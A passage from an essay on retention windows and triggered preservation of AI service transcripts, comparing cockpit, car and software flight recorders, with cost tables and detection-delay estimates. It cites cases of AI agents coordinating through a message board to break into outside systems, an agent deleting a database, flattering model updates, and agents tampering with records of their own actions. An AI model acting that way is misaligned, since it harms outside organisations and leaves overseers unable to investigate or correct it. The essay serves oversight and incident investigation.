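By then, memory had long stopped being the obstacle. The FAA found that a 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,209 more than a two-hour one, and sometimes hardly any more. It resisted refitting older aircraft because each would need a new unit, at $25,000 apiece for an estimated 23,273 aircraft, or about $582 million in total. The NTSB thought the number of aircraft was nearer 13,500 and that airlines could swap the units during routine maintenance.

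The other objection was privacy, which 37 of the 114 comments on the proposal raised. Some pilots feared that a 25-hour recording would expose them to scrutiny over earlier flights unrelated to the incident, and others feared that crews would speak less freely. The FAA decided that investigators' needs outweighed these concerns. It also said that it has no power over what an airline does with a recording once the recorder has been returned to the airline.

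It is safer for an AI service to delete records by age, and buy more storage when traffic grows, than to overwrite the oldest records whenever a fixed-size store fills up. The aircraft loop's 25 hours are hours of operation, so a recorder on a parked aircraft overwrites nothing. An AI service runs continuously, and a store of fixed size fills faster when traffic rises. A service that writes 200 gigabytes a day into a six-terabyte store keeps 30 days of records. If a new agent product raises traffic tenfold, that shrinks to three days without anyone deciding to shorten it. A malfunctioning agent could also produce so much text that it overwrites the record of its own earlier actions.

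### What a year of records costs

A service with 10 million sessions a day, each with 5,000 tokens of conversation at four bytes a token, would produce 200 gigabytes of text a day, or 73 terabytes a year. Activations for the same conversations, at 1.3 megabytes a token for the 70-billion-parameter model assumed earlier, would come to 65 petabytes a day.

Toor, who works for the storage company Cloudian, gives the 2026 list price of Amazon's standard cloud storage as $0.023 per gigabyte per month for the first 50 terabytes and $0.021 beyond 500 terabytes. *A hard drive sits in cold storage for $1 a month* (Rojas, 2026) puts archive storage far lower, at about $1 per terabyte per month. The table applies these prices to a full year of records, excluding backup copies, retrieval, request fees and the cost of making the text searchable.

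| Record | Written per day | Held after a year | Monthly bill, standard | Monthly bill, archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, 5,000 tokens a session | 200 GB | 73 TB | $1,700 | $73 |
| The same, plus 50 kB of tool results a session | 700 GB | 256 TB | $5,700 | $260 |
| Long agent sessions, 500,000 tokens each | 20 TB | 7.3 PB | $154,000 | $7,300 |
| The same agent sessions, with every model call logged in full | 2 PB | 730 PB | $15 million | $730,000 |
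| Activations for the 5,000-token sessions | 65 PB | 24,000 PB | $500 million | $24 million |

A company with 10 million sessions a day could therefore keep a year of conversations for about $20,000 a year. If these were long agent sessions with a hundred times as much text, storage would cost nearly $2 million a year, which is noticeable but still small for a service of that size.

The fourth row results from careless logging. An agent's harness typically sends the model the whole session so far with each new call. Suppose a session has 200 calls and each adds 2,500 tokens. The session contains 500,000 tokens, but the calls together contain 2,500 × (1 + 2 + … + 200), or about 50 million. A logger that saves every call in full therefore stores about a hundred times as much text as necessary. Saving only what is new in each call avoids this, provided that the log also records wherever the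 harness shortened or rewrote earlier text. Teams that log full calls may be tempted to truncate the records to save money, which damages the evidence.

AWS's *Amazon S3*, the price page for Amazon's storage service, also lists a 180-day minimum charge for the cheapest archive tier and a charge for 40 kilobytes of extra metadata on every archived object. A 5,000-token conversation takes up 20 kilobytes, so a company that archived each such conversation separately would pay for twice as much metadata as text. The company can reduce this overhead by packing thousands of conversations into one file, but it then has to rewrite the file when a user asks for one conversation to be deleted.

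Even with the six-month minimum charge, the archive is cheaper than standard storage for a 30-day window. A terabyte would cost about $6 in the archive and $23 in standard storage. But Rojas warns that retrieving data can cost 20 times a month's storage, so retrieving everything once would eliminate the saving.

*The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that solid-state and hard drives have both doubled in price because of demand from AI data centres. *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By Up To 35 Percent* (Kovar, 2026) reports that NetApp, a large supplier, raised the price of its hard-drive systems by up to 40% in the autumn. If cloud prices doubled too, a year of conversations would cost the service in the example $40,000 instead of $20,000, which would not change anyone's decision.

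Cost does force a service to overwrite activations. Even a 25-hour loop would hold 68 petabytes, cost about $1.4 million a month and have to record some 760 gigabytes every second. A large developer could afford that, but the loop would be of little use because so few incidents are discovered within a day. American government agencies had the same problem with packet captures, complete copies of network traffic that a federal rule required them to keep for 72 hours. Nextgov's *CISA Tells Agencies What to Prioritize to Meet Cybersecurity Log Mandate* (2023) noted that agencies were unlikely to detect a breach within that window, so the captures weren't always worth their cost. The case for keeping activations is even weaker, because a developer can usually recompute them from a complete transcript and the archived model.

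Deleting text after 30 days protects the privacy of the people in the transcripts, limits the damage a thief could do with the text, and reduces the AI company's exposure to lawsuits and court orders. These are better reasons for deletion than storage cost, which is rarely a good explanation.

### Testing a window against known delays

A company choosing a window W would like to know F(W), the share of incidents whose detection delay is no longer than W. If F(30 days) is 0.4, a 30-day window means that in 40% of incidents, someone who can preserve the record learns of the incident before any of the record is overwritten. In the other 60%, some or all of the record is already gone.

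Five of the incidents described earlier have usable delays for the AI system's developer or operator. We assume the delay was under 25 hours for Replit's deleted database, because its owner noticed quickly. It was at most 3 days for the GPT-4o update, at most 54 days for the Medicare breach, 68 days for OpenAI's agents, and between 182 and 242 days for Claude's January break-in. Among the affected organisations, Hugging Face needed at most 4 days, Services Australia 84, and the State Department 130 to 160 for the earliest visa form.

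| Window | Developer or operator in time (of 5) | Affected organisation in time (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 hours | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 30 days | 2 or 3 | 1 |
| Six months | 4 | 3 |
| One year | 5 | 3 |

The aviation window would have missed almost every incident on the list. Thirty days would have covered more of them, but not the ones that most alarmed governments. Six months would almost certainly have been too short for the January break-in, because it would have sufficed only if the break-in happened at the very end of January and staff found it at the very start of August. A year would have covered them all.

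Even if the five incidents were a random sample, a result of 2 out of 5 would be consistent with a true share anywhere between 5% and 85%. They are not a random sample, because they are only the cases that became public in enough detail to be dated.

The result also depends on which event counts as the start of an incident. OpenAI detected its agents' activity 68 days after the first note on the message board, but only 10 days after the first intruder action that Hugging Face could recover. With a 30-day window, OpenAI would still have had records of the whole break-in on July 19, but nothing from before June 19. It could have established what the agents did to Hugging Face, but it would have lost the notes in which they began to cooperate. In the Raine case, the rise in flagged messages took about four months. A company that measures detection delays from the moment of obvious harm will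 therefore choose too short a window.

The largest error comes from undetected incidents, which have no delay to measure and so are left out of F(W). The share of all incidents that a window catches is F(W) multiplied by the share that are ever detected. If half are never detected, a window with an F of 0.8 catches 40% of all incidents. Incidents could easily stay hidden, since none of the three organisations whose systems Claude models entered had noticed the break-ins by the time Anthropic announced them. F(W) also leaves out recent incidents with long delays, because an incident from autumn 2026 that will take a year to surface hasn't surfaced yet.

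A short window can also look adequate because it keeps a company from finding the incidents that would show it is too short. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, it could not have found the January break-in, and its list of known incidents would have contained only ones with shorter delays. A company in that position could sincerely report that it detects every incident within its window, but its figures would be almost no help in judging whether the window was long enough. It could only find out by keeping some records longer.

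Providers' defaults vary widely. In late 2025, OpenAI kept the inputs and outputs of its programming interface for up to 30 days to monitor abuse, while ChatGPT kept consumer conversations until the user deleted them. Google's Gemini app deleted activity after 18 months unless the user chose otherwise. Under consumer terms announced in August 2025, Anthropic kept conversations for five years if the user allowed training on them, and for 30 days otherwise. Companies revise such terms often. The five-year period is for training, so it is much longer than any of the known delays. The 30-day period for programming interfaces is the most troubling, because businesses build agents on them. A business can keep its own copy for longer, but if it doesn't, the provider's copy will usually be gone before an incident like the Medicare breach comes to light.

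### Searchable, retrievable and immutable storage

Companies don't have to keep all their records in the same form. A 2021 rule told US federal agencies to keep ordinary computer logs for 30 months, 12 in active storage and 18 in cold storage, according to *From M-21-31 to M-26-14* by Elastic, which sells software for searching logs. The White House budget office replaced that rule in May 2026 with memorandum M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026). The memorandum concludes that for most agencies, keeping vast quantities of logs "without clear utility" had been neither feasible nor cost-effective.

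This differs from the arithmetic above, in which a year of text costs very little, because a federal agency collects logs from every computer, account and network device it has, and it had to keep the first year of them active. Fast storage and search indexes cost far more than an archive. An AI company that indexed every transcript for instant search would also pay much more than the table suggests.

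The new baseline requires logs to be searchable for six months and retrievable for one year. "Searchable" means that analysts can run their detection tools on the data immediately. "Retrievable" means that they can use the data after an intermediate step, such as moving it out of an archive. Barmettler (2026), in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*, points out that the memorandum's maturity scale grants its second-highest grade, "Advanced", for only three months of searchable logs, so an agency can earn that grade and still fall short of the baseline.

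In August the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a Logging Reference Architecture to help agencies comply. It adds a category of immutable records, which are meant to serve as evidence and should be impossible to change. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* reports that CISA calls the distinction between searchable, archived and immutable records one of the most important storage decisions. An AI service could apply it by keeping recent transcripts searchable for its monitoring tools, moving older ones to an archive, and reserving immutable storage for the few that someone has already linked to an incident. It should not make every record immutable, because it could then no longer honour users' deletion requests.

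For the service with long agent sessions, keeping six months of records searchable and archiving the other six would cost about $81,000 a month in storage alone, compared with $154,000 for keeping the whole year in standard storage. For ordinary conversations, archiving would save less than $800 a month, which may not justify running two systems.

CISA also warns agencies against letting an analytics platform hold the only durable copy of an event, because such platforms process data as it arrives and can lose detail. AI services will be tempted to take a similar risk by having a model summarise each session, keeping the summary for years and deleting the text. Whoever wrote the summary instructions would have to foresee which details would matter. The first note on OpenAI's message board asked other agents to upload a file, and a summary of that session might well have left the note out.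 Nobody could check the summary once the text was deleted. According to Help Net Security, CISA treats the output of AI tools as derived data and wants agencies to preserve its link to the original record.

The baseline binds federal agencies, not AI companies, and was written with network intrusions in mind. It does cover some AI use. Barmettler writes that CISA wants agencies to log user prompts, system prompts, model outputs, and agents' decisions and actions. If an agency treats these as ordinary logs, it must keep its employees' prompts for at least a year, while the provider of the same model may keep them for 30 days or not at all.

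Moving a transcript to cheaper storage does little to protect the person in it, because a thief or a court can obtain an archived conversation almost as easily as a searchable one. The three categories help a company afford a long retention window, but the company still has to decide whether it should have one.

### How long to keep what

The best argument for keeping everything is that deletion can't be undone, whereas a company that keeps its transcripts this year can still delete them next year if they turn out to be useless or dangerous. No one can tell in advance which records will matter, and search methods improve. Anthropic could look for other serious break-ins in its second, larger search only because the old transcripts still existed. Next year's models may well find patterns in today's transcripts that no current tool can. The $20,000 a year it costs to keep everything is trivial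 compared with these benefits.

Those who favour short windows can accept all of that and still object, because the main drawback of keeping transcripts is the risk of exposing them, not the storage they need. The service in the example holds 300 million sessions with a 30-day window, 3.65 billion with a one-year window, and about 18 billion with a five-year window. These sessions include details of people's illnesses, marriages, debts and legal troubles, and a single theft or court order could expose all of them. If the chance of a theft in a given year is about the same whatever the window, the expected harm grows in proportion to W, whereas F(W) cannot exceed 1.

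Suppose a service has n incidents a year, saving the record of one is worth v, and each extra day of retention adds c a year in expected harm. Lengthening a window of W days by one day is then worthwhile as long as n × v × F′(W) is greater than c, where F′(W) is the share of incidents with a delay of almost exactly W days. Past some point, so few incidents have delays that long that another day does more expected harm than good. In the known cases, extending the window from 30 days to a year multiplies the number of exposed sessions by 12 and saves the records of two or three incidents out of five. Extending it from one year to five multiplies that number by five again and saves no additional records.

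I would not want to base a policy on this formula, because v and c are hard to estimate. Its last step is the most doubtful, because today's data can't include very long delays. Still, the formula shows why cheap storage doesn't settle whether to overwrite records, and why even someone who cares a great deal about investigations might want transcripts to expire eventually.

Pilots' worry about self-censorship also applies to AI services. People who expect a company to keep their words for years may not ask an AI model about a symptom or a violent partner. Companies' legal exposure is a weaker reason for deletion from the public's point of view, because a transcript that could hurt a company in court may be the one an investigator needs. A retention period designed to limit lawsuits will therefore limit investigations too.

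A company can avoid much of the conflict by keeping different kinds of records for different lengths of time. The four slowest incidents on record, counting the visa applications, all began in a developer's own tests or internal use. The transcripts came from agents working for the company, with no input from the public. The privacy case for deleting such transcripts early is weak, though they can still contain other people's data, as the Medicare case shows. The evidence for keeping them is stronger than for any other kind of record. OpenAI spoke of searching "billions" of evaluation and training runs. At two megabytes each, a billion runs would take up two petabytes, which costs about $43,000 a month in standard storage or $2,000 in an archive. Developers should keep these records for at least a year, and there seems to be no good reason not to keep them longer.

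It is harder to decide how long to keep records of customers' agents. These agents can damage outside systems just as internal agents can, and the owners of those systems may be equally slow to notice. The delays above are a reason to keep transcripts for six months to a year, but the transcripts may be full of a customer's confidential documents. The customer knows how sensitive its own documents are, so it is often better placed than the model provider to keep records for that long.

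For ordinary conversations, 30 days in the provider's own logs is easier to defend, particularly where users keep a history in their accounts. In the Raine case, the record that survived was the account history. But that history is unreliable, because users can delete conversations for bad reasons, or in despair, as well as for good reasons. Keeping everyone's logs for longer would fix this, but the provider would then also keep conversations that hundreds of millions of other people had wanted to erase.

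However, internal transcripts may account for the slow discoveries partly because developers have searched them thoroughly, while nobody has published a comparable search of customers' sessions. Slow incidents may be just as common in customers' sessions. A provider could find out by running an automated first pass like Anthropic's on customers' agent sessions on the last day before deletion. If the pass flagged just under 2% of sessions, as Anthropic's did, a service with 10 million sessions a day would have to review almost 200,000 of them daily before they were deleted.

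## What should cause a record to be preserved?

A service can decide which sessions to keep while they are still running, or much later, in a last search before deletion. Either way, it needs a trigger. Triggered capture means preserving the records around an event when a trigger fires. These must include records made before the event, because the cause of an incident usually comes before the first sign of it.

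Triggered preservation takes four steps. First, the recorder writes continuously into a circular buffer, like the loop in an aircraft recorder. Second, a trigger condition is met. Third, the recorder stops overwriting what the buffer already holds, which preserves the recent past. Fourth, it keeps recording for a set time to capture what happens next. In an air crash, the loss of power acts as the trigger and stops the overwriting, and there is no fourth step. Car recorders are designed to carry out all four.

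### How a car recorder decides

Nearly every new American car has an event data recorder, usually in the unit that controls the air bags. The federal regulation, as republished by CustomsMobile, distinguishes between capturing data, which means holding them in temporary memory, and recording them, which means saving the captured data permanently. The recorder constantly overwrites the temporary memory, which also loses its contents when the power fails. On an ordinary drive, the car captures data but doesn't record them.

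A change in speed of at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds triggers a car's recorder, as does the firing of an air bag or similar restraint. That change in speed is a deceleration of about 1.5 g. Hard braking on a dry road reaches about 1 g, which slows a car by only 5.3 km/h in the same time, so braking alone cannot trigger the recorder.

When the trigger fires, the recorder saves the speed, accelerator and brake readings from the seconds beforehand, and the change in speed for up to a quarter of a second after the collision began. In some cars, the recorder marks the start of the crash at a much smaller change in speed than the one needed to fire the trigger, 0.8 km/h within 20 milliseconds. The recorder also stores a yes-or-no entry for whether it saved the complete file, which would be useful in any preserved AI session.

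Data from crashes that fire an air bag gets stronger protection than data from milder ones. Under the rule reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 49.563.9 Data capture*, the recorder must lock the data from an air bag crash so that it can't be overwritten. The recorder keeps data from up to two milder events, and if there is no room for a new one, the manufacturer may have it either overwrite an old one or ignore the new one.

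Since 2012, US rules have required event data recorders in cars to keep the five seconds before a crash, with two readings a second. According to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a rule from the US road safety regulator, a study found that five seconds covered less than 1% of the total time in intersection crashes. Twenty seconds would cover up to 95% of the stages of crossing an intersection, including a driver rolling through a stop sign. The regulator therefore decided in 2024 to require 20 seconds at ten readings a second, or about 200 readings of each measurement instead of ten. In May 2026 it delayed the change. A quarter of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped cars must comply from September 2028, and all of them from September 2031.

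The upgrade costs between $0.87 and $2.20 per car. Some of that may pay for larger capacitors, which store enough electricity for the recorder to finish saving 20 seconds of data after a crash cuts the power.

The car's trigger can miss a fatal collision because it measures what happens to the car. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits an 80 kg pedestrian, the car loses about 2.5 km/h, less than a third of the threshold, so the recorder saves nothing even if the pedestrian dies. A trigger based on an AI service's own errors and outages can likewise miss damage to someone else's computer, as when OpenAI's agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal.

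### Deciding at the start, at the end or in hindsight

Operators of large websites faced a similar problem long before AI agents. A single request may pass through dozens of machines, and a trace is the combined record of what each machine did with it. Storing every trace in detail costs too much, so engineers keep only some. *Sampling*, a guide from the open-source tracing project OpenTelemetry, describes two ways to choose. In head sampling, the system decides whether to keep a trace as early as possible, usually at random. In tail sampling, it waits until all or most of the trace is available, so it can keep every trace that contains an error.

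*The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) aims to avoid the drawbacks of both head and tail sampling. Head sampling uses few resources, but some companies keep as few as one trace in 100,000, and because the choice is random, a failed request is no more likely to be kept than a successful one. Tail sampling finds the failures, but every machine must first send all its data to a central collector, which takes about 100 times the collecting capacity of a 1% head sample.

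The tracing system Hindsight uses retroactive sampling, which its developers compare to a dash-cam that saves the last hour of video after a jolt. Each machine writes a trace of every request into its own memory and doesn't send it anywhere at first. The request also leaves a "breadcrumb" on each machine, the address of another machine that handled it. If any machine detects a symptom, such as an error or a slow response, it fires a trigger that carries the request's identifier. A coordinator then follows the breadcrumbs from machine to machine, and each machine sets aside its part of the trace and sends it to the collector. The machines eventually overwrite everything else.

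Zhang and colleagues compared head sampling, tail sampling and Hindsight on a simulated application of 93 services, modelled on data from Alibaba. They marked 1% of requests at random as the ones worth keeping. A 1% head sample captured about 1% of them. Tail sampling captured nearly all of them at 1,000 requests a second, but only 71% at 2,000 and 28% at 3,000, because the overloaded system lost pieces of traces. Hindsight captured 99–100% at every load, up to 14,000 requests a second, and reduced the application's peak throughput by less than 3.5%.

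These results show how well Hindsight collects a trace once something has identified it. In this experiment, the test program marked some requests and reported each of them to Hindsight as soon as it finished. An AI service would first have to find its harmful sessions, and it would rarely find them that fast. With 100 megabytes of memory on each machine, Hindsight saved over 90% of the traces when Zhang and colleagues delayed the trigger by three seconds, but less than 20% when they delayed it by 6.4 seconds. The default memory of one gigabyte extends the limit on this delay to about a minute. Zhang and colleagues designed Hindsight for problems that software can detect and that show up soon after their cause, which rules out most of the AI incidents of 2026.

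An AI service can keep its loop of session text on disk, which gives a trigger 30 days or a year to fire instead of a minute. Transcripts are also small enough to send to one place, so the service can decide whether to preserve a record at the end of a session or long after. Hindsight's short loop in local memory makes more sense for bulky records that nobody can recompute later, such as video of an agent's screen or copies of the disk it was working on. A service might hold these for an hour and save them if the agent's session fails or a safety filter intervenes.

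Simpler versions are already in everyday use. In 2025, the programming language Go gained a built-in flight recorder that holds the last few seconds of a program's activity in memory. *Flight Recorder in Go 1.25* (Amedee and Knyszek, 2025) demonstrates it on a web server that usually responds within microseconds but sometimes takes over 100 milliseconds. The first slow response triggers a snapshot, which shows that a background task was blocking all the others while it waited for a reply from another server. Amedee and Knyszek recommend a buffer about twice as long as the event under investigation. This is easy for a five-second timeout, but much harder when the event might be an afternoon's work by one agent or two months of cooperation among hundreds of agents.

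### Triggers for an AI service

Some sessions should be marked for longer retention from the start. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep logs for longer when agents help with financial decisions, can make purchases from a user's accounts, or view content about weapons, even if nobody has reported a problem. This trigger depends on the setting, so there is no detection delay. However, it doesn't cover harm that arises from ordinary work, such as the research on medical spending that led to the Medicare breach, which few people would have listed as a dangerous task.

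Classifiers, programs that score text for signs of trouble, can trigger preservation during a session or shortly afterwards. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* describes a trigger of this kind for its consumer products. When a user deletes a conversation, Anthropic removes it from its storage within 30 days. If its automated systems flag a conversation as a violation of the usage policy, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. If both are kept for the maximum time, an investigator would have only the scores for the last five years.

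A usage policy mainly covers what customers do, so this trigger may not fire when an agent does something harmful to carry out a customer's innocent request. More generally, developers train classifiers to detect the problems they anticipate, so a classifier trained on threats and malicious code would probably not have flagged the first note on OpenAI's message board.

Another possible trigger is a tool call that a permission check refuses. This trigger is precise and takes little extra work to add, because the software making the check already registers the refusal. However, if the service preserves only the refused calls, it will keep records of harm that the safeguards prevented while overwriting the records of any harm they allowed. A refusal is more useful as a warning of what the agent may do next. The agent in the Medicare case turned to the portal after it had failed to get non-public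 data from another agency. A service that keeps recording after a refusal, and preserves the whole session, has a chance of catching the second attempt. It will still miss agents that misuse permissions they have, as OpenAI's agents did when they wrote their first notes.

User complaints add human judgment and can reveal problems that no developer anticipated. Anthropic keeps the data associated with a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a bug report for five years. But users are unlikely to report a harmful answer they like, and many liked the flattery of the GPT-4o update. Someone whom a chatbot has drawn into a crisis may be too loyal to it to complain. An agent running in a company's internal tests has no user to complain.

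Outages are hard to overlook, and engineers usually preserve the failed machine anyway, as OpenAI did in July. The preserved machine shows why it failed, but that may be only a small part of the incident. Agents that work smoothly towards a harmful end cause no outage, so a trigger based on outages would miss them.

An outside victim's report is strong evidence that something happened, but it usually arrives late, if at all. The victim won't know the session identifier and may have only a time, a network address or a stolen password, so the AI company needs to be able to search its logs by those to find and preserve the right session.

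All of these leave room for a manual hold, in which a person orders the service to stop deleting certain records. Anthropic, for example, automatically deletes the stored prompts and outputs of its most capable models unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), a forum post that offers an early proposal for criticism, gives the first six hours the heading "Preserve before interpreting". In that time, staff would secure the logs, note the exact model versions, restrict access and document the full sequence of prompts and outputs. Preservation comes first because a company under commercial and political pressure may settle on an explanation too soon, and then keep only the evidence that seems relevant to it.

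That order would have suited OpenAI on June 27, when on-call staff saw no need to stop the test. Stopping a test is expensive and someone has to justify it, whereas a hold costs almost nothing and doesn't interrupt anyone's work, so a company can let junior staff place one on suspicion alone.

Even a hold placed promptly can save only records that have not yet been overwritten. With a 30-day window, a hold on June 27 would have reached back only to May 28, more than two weeks after the first note. A hold around May 26, when an internal team saw agents using the board, would have saved that note.

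### What a good classifier saves

Suppose a service has 10 million sessions in a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier flags 80% of harmful sessions (its recall) and 0.1% of harmless ones (its false positive rate). If the service preserves every flagged session, it keeps 80 harmful sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones. The other 20 harmful sessions stay in the loop with nearly 10 million harmless ones.

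Harmful sessions are so rare that they make up fewer than one in a hundred of the preserved sessions, even though the classifier wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. A much better classifier would have the same problem to a lesser degree. At 70 kilobytes a session, a day's flagged sessions take up 0.7 gigabytes, and a full year of them would cost about $6 a month to store. But reading one day's flagged sessions at five minutes each would take 840 hours, so keeping up would require more than 100 people working full time.

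The service should therefore preserve flagged sessions automatically, before anyone reviews them. It can also use a looser threshold for preservation than for review. If a looser setting flagged 95% of harmful sessions and 2% of harmless ones, the service would preserve 15 more harmful sessions a day, along with about 190,000 more harmless ones. Storage would still cost little, and the main drawback would be the loss of privacy for the people in those sessions.

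The 80 harmful sessions may also sit unrecognised among the other 10,000 for months after they are preserved. The trigger gives investigators more time to find them. If the service keeps flagged sessions for two years, the records will still exist when a victim comes forward after eight months.

The trigger and the loop work together. Let r be the share of incidents that the trigger preserves, and recall that F(W) is the share of incidents that someone learns about within the retention window W. The trigger saves r. Of the remaining 1 − r, a share F(W) comes to light in time for someone to place a hold. The total share preserved is therefore

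r + (1 − r)F(W).

With r = 0.8 and F(W) = 0.4, this is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88. Of the 100 harmful sessions, the trigger saves 80, people save another 8 before deletion, and 12 are lost.

| Recall of the trigger | Share preserved if F(W) = 0.4 | Share preserved if F(W) = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

A longer window helps most when the trigger misses many incidents. Raising F(W) from 0.4 to 0.9 preserves the records of another 35% of all incidents if the trigger's recall is 0.3, but only another 10% if it is 0.8. A company that wants to delete ordinary sessions quickly therefore needs good evidence that its trigger catches most incidents.

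The formula assumes independence: people discover the incidents the classifier missed just as quickly as the ones it flagged. This is probably too optimistic, because a subtle incident is likely to escape both the classifier and people. If people discover only 10% of the missed incidents in time, the share preserved falls from 0.88 to 0.82. The formula can also underestimate the share. A coding agent that deletes a database may produce a polite transcript that the classifier misses, but the owner will report it within the hour. With the same r and F(W), the true share could be anything from 0.8, if people find none of the missed incidents in time, to 1, if they find them all.

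A more basic problem is that a company can't measure recall, r, on real traffic from flagged sessions alone, because it also needs to know about the harmful sessions that the classifier missed. It can measure recall on test cases its staff have written, but those cover only the kinds of harm the staff already had in mind.

### Why keep sessions in which nothing happened?

Triggered records give a distorted picture of the service. In the example, about 0.8% of the preserved sessions are harmful, nearly 800 times the true rate. If the number of flagged sessions doubles after an update, the model may have become worse, but the company may also have gained users or changed the classifier.

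The distortion also affects the search for causes. Suppose 60% of the preserved harmful sessions involved a web browser. The browser would be a strong lead if only 6% of ordinary sessions used one, but not if 60% did. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, tells its customers that they need records of healthy requests for comparison. It says a sample of these is enough, while customers might keep every request that ends in an error.

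An AI service can do the same by keeping a baseline sample of sessions chosen at random, whether or not anything went wrong. OpenTelemetry's guide describes a simple method in which the service applies a fixed formula to each session's identifier and keeps the session if the result falls below a certain value. If the gateway, the model server and the tools all use the same formula, they keep the same sessions without having to communicate.

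A 0.1% sample from a service with 10 million sessions a day would contain 10,000 sessions a day, which is plenty for common behaviour. The earlier comparison of flattering replies needed about 1,050 from each version of the model, so one day's sample from before an update and one from after would be more than enough. OpenTelemetry notes that busy systems can often sample 1% or less, because a sample's accuracy depends mostly on how many records it contains and very little on what share of the total they are.

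The sample is much weaker for rare behaviour. If reviewers read all 10,000 sessions and find no example of some harmful behaviour, they can be 95% confident only that it occurs in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 sessions, which still allows up to 3,000 cases a day. If 100 sessions a day were harmful, the sample would include about 36 of them in a year, seven of which the classifier had missed. The company could then estimate that the classifier's recall was between about 67% and 93%. To do so, someone, or more likely another model, would have to examine the year's sample of 3.65 million sessions and recognise the harmful ones.

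The sample is almost useless for investigating a single case. If a customer reports that an agent sent a medical file to a stranger last Tuesday, the chance that the sample contains that session is one in a thousand. Amedee and Knyszek call random sampling a "non-starter" for finding the cause of a specific issue, and the 1% head sample in the Hindsight experiment supports their view.

Sampling by session also obscures patterns that develop over many sessions. In a case like *Raine v. OpenAI*, where the alleged harm built up over months, a 0.1% sample would probably contain none of the person's conversations, and at best one or two. A company that wants to study slow changes in how people use its models would have to sample whole accounts. It could make that sample much smaller and ask the users for consent.

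The sampling rate can vary. OpenTelemetry suggests keeping more records from a newly deployed service, and an AI company could keep 5% of sessions in the first week of a new model and 0.1% afterwards. It would need to store the sampling rate with each session so analysts can count each one kept from the first week as 20 sessions and each later one as 1,000.

### How far should a hold reach?

When a trigger fires in one session, the cause may lie in another. The recorder in PyTorch, a widely used software library for training AI models, is designed with this in mind. In a large training run, many processors have to exchange results in step. If one waits too long for the others (ten minutes by default), it raises an alarm and the run stops. PyTorch's *Flight Recorder* explains that the processor that raises the alarm first is rarely the one at fault. The software therefore keeps a small circular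 buffer for every processor and saves all of them after an alarm. It sends the signal to save over a separate channel because the usual one may be stuck. At Meta, nearly 100% of these attempts save the complete set.

"Save everything" is a clear instruction for a training run, which has a known list of members, but an AI service has to choose how much to preserve. The narrowest scope is a single session, about 70 kilobytes in the earlier example, which is enough when a customer-service agent sends one payment to the wrong account. A hold on the user's whole account adds their other sessions, and nothing narrower would have been useful in the Raine case. An account hold reveals far more about the person, so a single flag from an unreliable classifier is a poor reason for one, and repeated flags over several weeks are a better reason.

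When agents work together, a hold on one agent's records has to extend to the linked records of the others. In an example from *The Benefit of Hindsight*, ten slow requests clogged a file system's queue, and the trigger fired on a different request stuck behind one of them. Zhang and colleagues had set the trigger to save the ten previous requests as well, so it also preserved the slow ones. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposed logging design, would record the links between AI agents directly. When one agent gives a task to another, the second agent's log would store the first agent's identity, a reference to the entry in the first agent's log, and the authority the first agent passed on. An investigator or an automatic hold could then follow the chain of requests between agents.

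OpenAI's agents, however, were also linked by the notes on their message board. Following those links requires a log that records which session wrote each shared file and which sessions later read it. With such a log, a hold on an agent caught reading the message board in late May could also have covered the author of the first note.

A hold that follows every link between sessions can soon cover nearly every session. If each session is linked to 20 others, the hold can reach 8,000 sessions in three steps and 3.2 million in five. Some links also mean very little. For example, every agent that installed software from OpenAI's package server contacted the same machine. A sensible rule would follow only files that agents themselves had created, stop after two or three steps, and let a person extend the hold from there.

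Problems with a model version affect everyone who uses it, but they rarely justify preserving everyone's sessions. For the GPT-4o update, investigators needed the two versions of the model, the system prompts, the training and test records, and a baseline sample from before and after the change. Preserving all sessions from a 30-day window would add 300 million transcripts, or 21 terabytes. A short hold on all sessions might be justified if a new version had a rare but very dangerous fault and nobody knew which sessions it had affected. The company could then suspend deletion for two weeks, search the sessions, and resume deleting those it didn't need.

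A provider can also set a rule in advance for a class of models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* announced that from June 9, 2026, the company would keep all prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days on every platform that offers them, with no option for zero data retention. This rule creates a recording loop rather than a trigger, but a trigger needs that loop to preserve earlier records. If a provider stores nothing, a trigger can only start recording from the moment it fires.

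A hold also needs to cover records created after it begins, which is the fourth step of triggered capture. Hindsight keeps a trace marked after collecting it, in case the request is still running. AI agents can leave work for agents that don't exist yet. On July 19, later agents used keys left over from OpenAI's first group. A hold on the first group's sessions would have missed the later agents, but a hold on every session that touched the server would have included both.

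Links between organisations are the hardest to follow. Zhang and colleagues point out that a trace becomes incomplete as soon as the first machine overwrites its part, so the shortest retention period in the system limits the whole trace. If a travel company keeps its logs for a year, the model's developer for 30 days and the booking service for seven, investigators can reconstruct a full session only during the first week. After that, they can do so only if all three were told to keep their records before overwriting them. Hindsight's coordinator can alert every machine in less than a tenth of a second, even when overloaded, because one operator runs them all. Alerts between organisations can take much longer, and OpenAI took at least 29 days to alert Services Australia.

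## How separate should the recorder be from the system it records?

A hold can preserve only what the recorder has already stored, and only if nobody has altered it since. A fault may stop the recorder along with the system it records. An intruder may break into a machine and delete the log of the break-in. An AI agent may interfere with the record of its own actions, either to hide them or because the recorder got in the way of its task. The company that runs the service may delete a record that would embarrass it. Recorder independence should protect against all four, but a measure that stops one often doesn't stop the others.

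### Faults, intruders, agents and operators

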